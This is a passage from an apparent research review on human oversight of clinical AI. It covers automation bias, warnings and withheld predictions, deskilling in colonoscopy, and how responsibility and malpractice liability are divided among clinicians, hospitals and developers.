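The study did find that an AI asked for its opinion second may anchor on the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand, and in 3% when it had not, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard the physician's answers. The AI's agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation of the physician's opinion. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case in a separate conversation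 and comparing the two opinions afterwards.

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion also spent about a minute longer on each case, or a minute and a half if the comparison leaves out six who did not follow the instructions. At the larger figure, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend an extra half hour on them.

### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning shows the clinician which outputs to check more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial of this approach with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

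Half of the physicians in the trial saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

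If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be substantial protection, given that 20 hours of training had not prevented errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. But the physicians received both signals together, so it's unclear whether a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy would have helped without the traffic light.

The traffic light also gives physicians the combined opinion of three other AI models, besides prompting them to think, so some physicians may have avoided errors by trusting those models instead of ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, which probably made the errors easier for the other models to detect. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, other models may make the same ones, because they were trained on much of the same text. All four models could also approve a drug that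 once made a patient faint if his record omits this, and the doctor would see a green light.

A warning system can therefore make doctors less careful when it misses an error. Red lights can also lead doctors to override correct recommendations, and can cause alert fatigue if they appear too often. To judge the trade-off, researchers would need to report doctors' scores separately for correct and flawed recommendations at each colour of light.

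### Withholding doubtful outputs

The software can withhold an output instead of adding a warning, leaving the decision to the clinician. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. Designers often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real hospital patients who were seriously short of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways), or none of them. The clinicians had to make separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

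Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the others, the software hid the predictions it classed as potentially harmful and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The message meant that the AI was giving no prediction either way, and these clinicians had to confirm that they understood it.

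For the treatments where the AI had a potentially harmful prediction, the results were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they had no AI. For example, if the software showed that heart failure was likely but showed no prediction for pneumonia, a clinician might give the diuretic and forget the antibiotic. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing prediction as a "no", or that the conditions shown came to mind more easily.

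Clinicians who had used decision support before missed treatments two percentage points more often when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. The increase was 13 points for clinicians who had not used it. This may mean that people learn what a withheld prediction means. But the experienced group also had more physicians and more older clinicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

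A real system would probably do worse, because it can't identify which of its outputs are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions and hid all of them, along with a few correct ones. A working system has to hide its lowest-confidence outputs instead. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and it withholds 150, including 60 of the wrong ones. Clinicians then see 850 outputs, 40 of them wrong. These are high-confidence errors, and clinicians may trust them more because they believe the software has already removed the doubtful cases.

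Withholding an AI prediction seems most suitable when giving an unnecessary treatment would do more harm than missing a needed one. The reverse is often true for severe pneumonia, so software that withholds a prediction should at least require the clinician to record a decision on that condition.

### When the AI explains itself

A 2023 experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave reason to doubt that showing clinicians why an AI reached its answer helps them notice when the reason is bad. The researchers showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of respiratory failure with an AI's predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

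With a reasonably accurate AI, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with heatmaps, which show where the model found its evidence but leave the clinician to work out why it matters. Clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help them recover the lost accuracy, even when the highlighted areas were thin bones instead of the lungs.

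In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult published cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

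Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. A brief answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list by 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

The figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the brief answer (30.6%). They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the steps, and GPT-4 was right more often when it had to write them out (80% of cases compared with 75%). Both effects would raise the radiologists' accuracy without making them better at detecting mistakes.

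Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the accuracy of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of answer were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage disappeared, perhaps because fewer cases remained.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first suggestion was wrong. When the explanation was wrong too, radiologists chose that suggestion 80% of the time. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon, so it is surprising that an AI's list had the opposite effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

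Step-by-step reasoning also took 189 words on average, three times as many as the brief answer. A doctor with a minute for each patient may not read all of it, though radiologists in an experiment might. An explanation would probably help more in a clinic if it pointed to something the clinician could check. For example, a cardiologist who reads "Weight up 2 kg, no report of vomiting or dizziness" can ask the patient about both symptoms, whereas a fluent paragraph about fluid retention may only make the dose seem right.

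### Measuring how well clinicians review

A hospital that adopts any of these remedies still needs to check how well its own clinicians review AI outputs. How often they agree with the AI is a poor measure of this. Suppose two cardiologists each receive dose recommendations for 1,000 patients, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 50, so both agree with the AI 95% of the time. The first corrects 45 errors and replaces five correct doses with wrong ones, which leaves 940 patients on the right dose. The second corrects only five errors and replaces 45 correct doses with wrong ones, which leaves 860 on the right dose.

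To tell the two apart, the hospital needs the same records for each case that Campagner and colleagues used: initial judgement, AI output and final decision. Once it knows the right answer, it can sort the cases like this:

| Initial judgement | AI output | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Clinician resisted the error | Clinician followed the error |
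| Wrong | Right | AI corrected the clinician | False override |
| Right | Right | Both agreed | Clinician abandoned a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Clinician found the answer on reflection | Neither found the answer |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion and made them worse in 12. An average score would show only the net gain. Such changes can't be counted for the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first, because they had recorded no earlier answer. This is a good reason for clinicians to record their own answer first in at least a sample of cases. Doing so in one case in ten would take the doctor with 20 cases a day about three minutes.

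It is hard to know whether a clinical judgement was right. A biopsy may show whether a lump was cancer, but nobody can observe how a patient with heart failure would have done on a different dose. Hospitals can ask a panel of experts, but experts disagree and their time is expensive.

A hospital could test whether clinicians catch AI errors by adding old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to their queues, just as airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. The hospital would block any resulting order and tell the clinician the right answer straight away. It should also include surprising recommendations that are correct, because otherwise a clinician could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

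A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one clinician catches mistakes. If a cardiologist catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 80 errors and the same success rate, the range narrows to about 70% to 88%, so a hospital would do better to pool the results of a whole department. The planted errors should also resemble the software's real ones, because a tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than a dose that is wrong only for patients with weak kidneys.

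Clinicians can't telephone the patient in an old case, so this method tests how well they review the output but not what they learn from contact with the patient. A cardiologist who would have discovered the vomiting on a call may seem a poor reviewer when working only from a screen. To test direct involvement, a hospital could use actors, as Lawton and colleagues did, and give them a script that includes a fact missing from the record.

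Few hospitals seem to measure any of this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. At most, this shows that researchers rarely report how oversight works after launch. Yesil goes too far in concluding that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, because a hospital may have a monitoring committee that the researchers had no reason to mention in a paper about building the model. Yesil also doesn't name the review, which makes the claim hard to check.

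### How deskilling differs from automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after long use of AI assistance. It develops over months or years and becomes apparent when the clinician works without the AI, whereas automation bias affects individual decisions made with it. If an endoscopist, who examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, ignores a growth because the software did not mark it, that could be automation bias. If she has used the software for a year and now misses similar growths when it is switched off, deskilling is a possible explanation.

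Deskilling can make automation bias more dangerous, because clinicians who have lost a skill can't use it to catch the AI's errors. However, the two problems have different remedies. A warning light may improve an endoscopist's immediate decision, but it gives her no practice in finding growths herself.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopy to examine the large bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

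At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for nearly 28 years on average.

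Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

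Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any software. After it was introduced, they found them in 22.4% of patients without it and 25.3% with it, which was still below the original rate. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre took the study to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a drop in unaided detection could distort randomised trials, because AI will look better than it is if using it on some days makes doctors worse on the others.

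The comparison over time was not randomised, though. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, and did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of patients. The decline was also steepest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by chance.

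The speed of the decline is another reason to be cautious about concluding that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to lose a skill that quickly after practising it for decades. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software because they had grown used to its help. A missed adenoma is as bad for the patient either way, but a habit of inattention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

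The journal later published a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, with a reply in which the researchers called their study hypothesis-generating. Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable reading. They argue that when software reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. In their view, this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities clinicians need if the software fails or misleads them.

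### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

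| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. The software helped only the less experienced endoscopists, and once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that group did no better afterwards than at the start.

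The trial does not directly contradict the Polish result, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI on some days, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the explanation that the Polish endoscopists were paying less attention.

The trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with a fall in unaided detection from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced endoscopists were still gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Three of these seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided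 detection also held steady after AI was introduced.

There is even less research on other kinds of clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the literature on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Nobody knows whether a cardiologist who has accepted an AI's doses for two years gets worse at choosing doses without it.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

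An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. Her supervisors could fail to notice for years, because she performs well with the software on and they never see her work without it.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that these endoscopists detected more adenomas when they used AI. It concludes that the priority for future research is how using AI affects trainees' later performance without it. The Norwegian trial can't show this effect in trainees, because all of its endoscopists had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software. It did find that the software raised less experienced doctors' detection rates but that the improvement didn't last, which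 suggests that they learned little from using it.

One reason may be that AI changes how endoscopists search. In a letter published with the one from van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on. They worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's markings instead of growths. They also point out that the software doesn't warn an endoscopist who withdraws the tube too fast or leaves part of the bowel unseen. They want trainees to have regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence.

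If the software always proposes the dose, a trainee learning to treat heart failure may never learn which questions would have led her to choose a different one. She could instead examine the patient and write down a dose and her reason for it before seeing the recommendation. Her supervisor could then discuss with her any differences between the two doses, including cases where the software was wrong.

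### Scheduled practice without AI

To help experienced clinicians maintain their skills as well, van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI. A hospital that tracks only the combined result could see a steady detection rate while its doctors' unaided ability declined.

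Scheduled practice is a sensible proposal, but no trial has tested whether it preserves skill. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the AI software arrived, its endoscopists still worked without it in 47% of colonoscopies, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, yet their detection without it fell. If AI caused the fall, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may need feedback on their practice, such as reviewing the recording with the software on to learn what they missed.

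Working without AI can also harm patients. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found a growth of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of patients with AI and, at first, in 31.9% without it. At those rates, about eight in every 100 patients examined on a day without AI would have a missed growth that the software might have helped to find. Simulated cases avoid this risk but take clinicians away from patients. Having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's also avoids most of the risk, because patients still benefit from both opinions.

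To test whether practising without AI helps clinicians keep their skills, researchers could randomly assign them to use AI all the time, to use it but also have scheduled unaided practice with feedback, or not to use it. They would test everyone without AI after three months and after a year, and test them again a few weeks after removing the AI. A decline that disappeared within those weeks would suggest lapsed attention, while one that persisted would be better evidence of lost skill.

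## Who answers for the decision

Even a well-practised clinician with accurate software will sometimes choose a treatment that harms a patient. The patient may then want an explanation, compensation, or a change that protects future patients. Some physicians argue that a clinician must stay involved because only a clinician can properly answer for what happened, even if an AI would have chosen just as well. Critics object that clinicians then take blame that belongs to hospitals and developers.

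### The argument from accountability

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make the case for the clinician in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. Their argument therefore doesn't require doctors to be more accurate. It has four premises:

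1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should bear.
2. Someone must answer for that choice.
3. Only a person with a stake in the outcome can do so.
4. That person owns the decision only if they still reason about it.

They conclude that clinicians should keep making treatment decisions and answering for them, however accurate AI becomes.

Most treatment decisions involve a choice between risks. For the woman with heart failure, a higher diuretic dose may injure her kidneys and a lower one may leave fluid in her lungs. Parsons and Rodman add that guidelines rest on trials whose participants may have had fewer illnesses than the patient, or different goals. But renewing a skin cream that has worked for years involves hardly any choice between risks. The patient should also have a large say in which risks she takes. But even if she accepts the risk of fainting,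 she can't answer for whether anyone told her how likely it was.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, facing discipline, or paying for the harm, and one can happen without the others. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, compensates patients for treatment injuries without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. A patient can therefore receive compensation without anyone answering for the decision, but only someone who knows the reasons for the decision can explain it.

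The claim that only a person with a stake can answer for a decision is more doubtful. Parsons and Rodman contrast the clinician with "a system with nothing to lose", which rules out the AI but not a hospital or a developer, since both can lose money and reputation. They can also withdraw faulty software from every ward, which no single clinician can do. But unless one of its staff considered the case, a hospital can't give a reason for exposing this patient to this risk. It can only explain why it adopted the software and how often the software is wrong. That may satisfy someone whose acne cream caused a rash, but it would not tell the woman with heart failure why nobody had asked whether she was vomiting.

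Having a stake may not improve a clinician's decisions either. Parsons and Rodman point out that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a biopsy to protect herself, so her stake helps the patient only if other people blame her for the right things.

Under this argument, the clinician must still reason about the case, so a signature alone is not enough. A doctor who approves sixty recommendations an hour is formally accountable for them, but on Parsons and Rodman's account she does not own those decisions. To own them, she would need the time, knowledge, authority and practical ability to intervene, all of which meaningful oversight requires.

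A clinician who reasons independently about every case will also sometimes override a correct output. Parsons and Rodman could best reply that clinicians can concentrate on the choice of risks, since patients might not agree that ownership is worth a few extra errors. A cardiologist might accept the software's estimate that a higher dose would halve the woman's chance of going into hospital, and still work out with her whether that is worth a month of disrupted mornings.

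### The clinician as a shield

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident involving a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and they made serious mistakes. Elish argues that blaming the pilots alone diverts attention from the automation, which had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

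Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a clinic could put doctors in the same position. The clinic buys software that outperforms its doctors and asks them only to check the outputs. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic also gives them more patients. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. If a patient is harmed, they could bear more of the liability than their part in the decision warrants, even though the clinic designed the workflow.

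Developers have a commercial reason to want clinicians to answer for the decision. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that developers use the clinician's review to move risk out of their products and onto users. They often leave it vague whether the clinician should rely on the output or evaluate the patient independently first, so a doctor who relied on it may learn only after an accident that she should have made her own evaluation. Hardian advises companies that make medical AI and would like them to sell more autonomous products, so it is not neutral. But its account of developers' motives is more credible because Hardian is criticizing its own customers.

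The moral crumple zone is compatible with Parsons and Rodman's argument. By their standard, a doctor who can't reason about a case doesn't own the decision, so they have no reason to defend the clinic in the example. The disagreement is about what to do while hospitals won't give clinicians enough time to reason. In that situation, their argument implies that nobody properly owns the decision, but courts may still hold the clinician liable. Price (2026) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medicine.

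### When the doctor sees a cyst and the AI suspects cancer

The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon and colleagues' analysis for *The BMJ* is in a much better position than the doctors in that clinic, because she has examined the thyroid nodule, or lump, herself. But whichever opinion she follows, the possible costs to her differ from the costs to her patient:

| Her choice | If the nodule is benign | If the nodule is cancer |
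|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's flag | The patient has a needless biopsy, and the doctor loses little | The patient gets an earlier diagnosis, and the doctor avoids an error |
| Override it | The patient avoids the biopsy, and the doctor spends time recording her reasons and reassuring the patient | The patient gets a late diagnosis, and the doctor may face a lawsuit |

A needless biopsy can lead to more treatment. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* lists repeated scans, unclear laboratory results and avoidable surgery among the consequences of investigating too many nodules. Only 7–15% of thyroid nodules are cancerous, according to *Assessing Detection Accuracy of Computerized Sonographic Features and Computer-Assisted Reading Performance*.

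Suppose 100 patients have a nodule that the doctor considers benign but the AI flags as suspicious, and five of them have cancer. If the doctor accepts every flag, 95 patients have a needless biopsy so that five can avoid a delayed diagnosis. Whether the biopsies are worthwhile depends partly on how fast the cancers would grow. The choice is simpler for the doctor, because any of the five delays could lead to a lawsuit, while few patients sue over a needless biopsy.

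She could reduce the conflict by repeating the scan or asking a colleague to look. A second image may change the AI's label, as it did when different operators scanned the same patients in Copenhagen. But this takes time, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues mainly object that the loop adds such work for clinicians who are already short of time and attention. It depends on their ability to care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors, which makes them the "final guarantors" of the system's safety.

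The example is a good argument against making the endocrinologist bear the whole risk of disagreeing with the AI, but not against giving her the final say, since the examination may have given her information the AI doesn't have.

### How malpractice law treats AI advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient must generally prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that both the United States and Germany broadly follow this pattern. The parties often dispute the breach. Courts once looked mainly at what doctors customarily did, but they increasingly ask what a competent doctor would reasonably have done in the circumstances.

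Under that standard, a doctor who follows an AI's wrong recommendation may be liable if a careful colleague would have noticed the problem. She may escape liability for rejecting a correct recommendation if she had good reasons at the time.

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides the case after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive. Many cases settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

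In 2019, Price and two other legal scholars suggested that doctors would be safest from liability if they gave standard care whatever the AI recommended. That would discourage them from using AI to tailor treatment to unusual patients. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the prediction on about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

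Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. The average ratings were:

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
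| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The results gave little support to the prediction that standard care is always safest. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice above one who gave the standard dose against it. In 2023, the difference between the two doctors' ratings was too small to distinguish from chance.

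Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's support. Among US adults, that support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, but by only 0.42 in 2023. The pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the AI's influence was about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the two experiments also used different recruitment companies and slightly different questions.

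By 2023, even the least popular choice scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings show that participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting AI advice, but not that they presumed those doctors negligent. Participants heard no experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not judge as court-appointed experts would.

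### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

People seem more inclined to hold a doctor liable for overlooking something that an AI detected. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one scenario, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and participants decided whether the radiologist was liable.

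Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario mentioned no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's answer alone changed how participants judged that mistake.

Participants became more lenient when they learned how often the AI's "normal" results are wrong. With that information, only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleeding. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect".

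In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether it matters how the radiologist works. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks down clots, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible brain damage.

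AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. When the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, which is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

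AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that looking only once may seem like passively deferring to the AI. That explanation is odd because the radiologist had contradicted the AI. Participants may have thought one look was careless. They may also have valued the unaided opinion more than the extra look, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the second radiologist provided both.

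The second look didn't help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleeding both times. Real radiologists might catch more by working this way, but doctors in the heart-sound experiment who judged first were no better at resisting a failing AI. Double reading could therefore take more of radiologists' time and protect them in court without making patients safer.

### Whether fear of liability makes doctors defer

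These experiments measure how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the doctor's overall risk also depends on how likely the harm is:

risk of liability = probability of harm × probability of liability if harm occurs

A doctor with good evidence that the AI is wrong can be less likely to be held liable if she rejects its advice, although jurors may judge the rejection more harshly. For example, if following the AI's dose has a 10% chance of harming a patient and a court would then hold the doctor liable 30% of the time, her risk of liability is 3%. If overriding the AI has a 2% chance of causing harm and a court would then hold her liable 60% of the time, her risk is 1.2%.

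When AI is used to detect disease, fear of liability probably leads clinicians to order extra tests more than to defer to the AI. A radiologist has a reason to order another scan whether they doubt the AI's flag or see something suspicious on a scan it labelled normal. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety, discomfort and further tests for patients.

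For treatment decisions, the incentive conflicts with Parsons and Rodman's view that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". In all four groups, the doctor who gave an unusual dose when the AI had recommended the standard one received the lowest average rating. The scenarios varied only the AI's recommendation and the doctor's decision, so the results don't show how participants would have judged a doctor who changed the dose because of what the patient wanted.

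There is much less evidence on whether doctors respond to this incentive. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* reports that legal uncertainty leads doctors to use AI to confirm their own work rather than to improve it, which is closer to avoidance than deference. Doctors also followed wrong advice in experiments where no patient could sue them, so deference doesn't require fear of a lawsuit. To measure the effect, researchers could give clinicians the same cases and tell half of them that the hospital would cover any claim if they recorded their reasons. If fear matters, that half should override the AI more often, and the researchers could count how many overrides were correct.

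Hospitals can reduce the imbalance without waiting for such a trial. If a doctor has to write a justification only when she disagrees with the AI, agreement is the easier choice. A hospital could ask for one sentence either way. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, already has a framework for documenting decisions made with AI, as described by Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*

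### Matching responsibility to the failure

*Beyond the Algorithm* distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction matters because a doctor can owe the patient an explanation even when the hospital or developer should pay compensation.

Suppose the woman with heart failure takes a double dose of her diuretic, faints and breaks her hip. If she had told the cardiologist she was vomiting and he doubled the dose without a good reason, he misjudged his patient. He had the information and the authority to protect her, so he should answer for the decision. Parsons and Rodman's argument fits this case best.

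If the hospital gave the cardiologist one minute per recommendation and no time to phone anyone, the main failure is in how it deployed the software. The hospital set the workload and could have changed it. *New guidance on responsible use of AI (2026)* lists other tasks under a hospital's control, including testing software on local data, checking it regularly for bias, training staff for their roles and reporting safety events. A deployment can fail even when the software works as designed. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes Google's trial of its eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand, where the software rejected about a fifth of the photographs, partly because nurses had to take them in poorly lit rooms.

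If an update makes the software misread patients' weights, the developer should answer for the fault. An American algorithm shows why individual clinicians can't be responsible for such faults. It used the cost of patients' past care to identify who needed extra help. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. A doctor reviewing one patient's score could not see this pattern.

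Holding a developer to account is difficult in practice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that when nobody can see how a model reached its answer, it is hard to prove that a defect caused the injury. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of health-care AI liable.

Many accidents will also involve several failures at once. The developer may have released a faulty update that the hospital should have tested and the cardiologist could have questioned. There are several ways to divide responsibility in such a case:

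- The clinician answers for everything as the final decision-maker. The patient knows whom to sue, but the hospital and developer have less reason to fix their own mistakes.
- Each party pays according to its fault. This is fairer, but the patient may have to prove what went wrong inside software she can't inspect.
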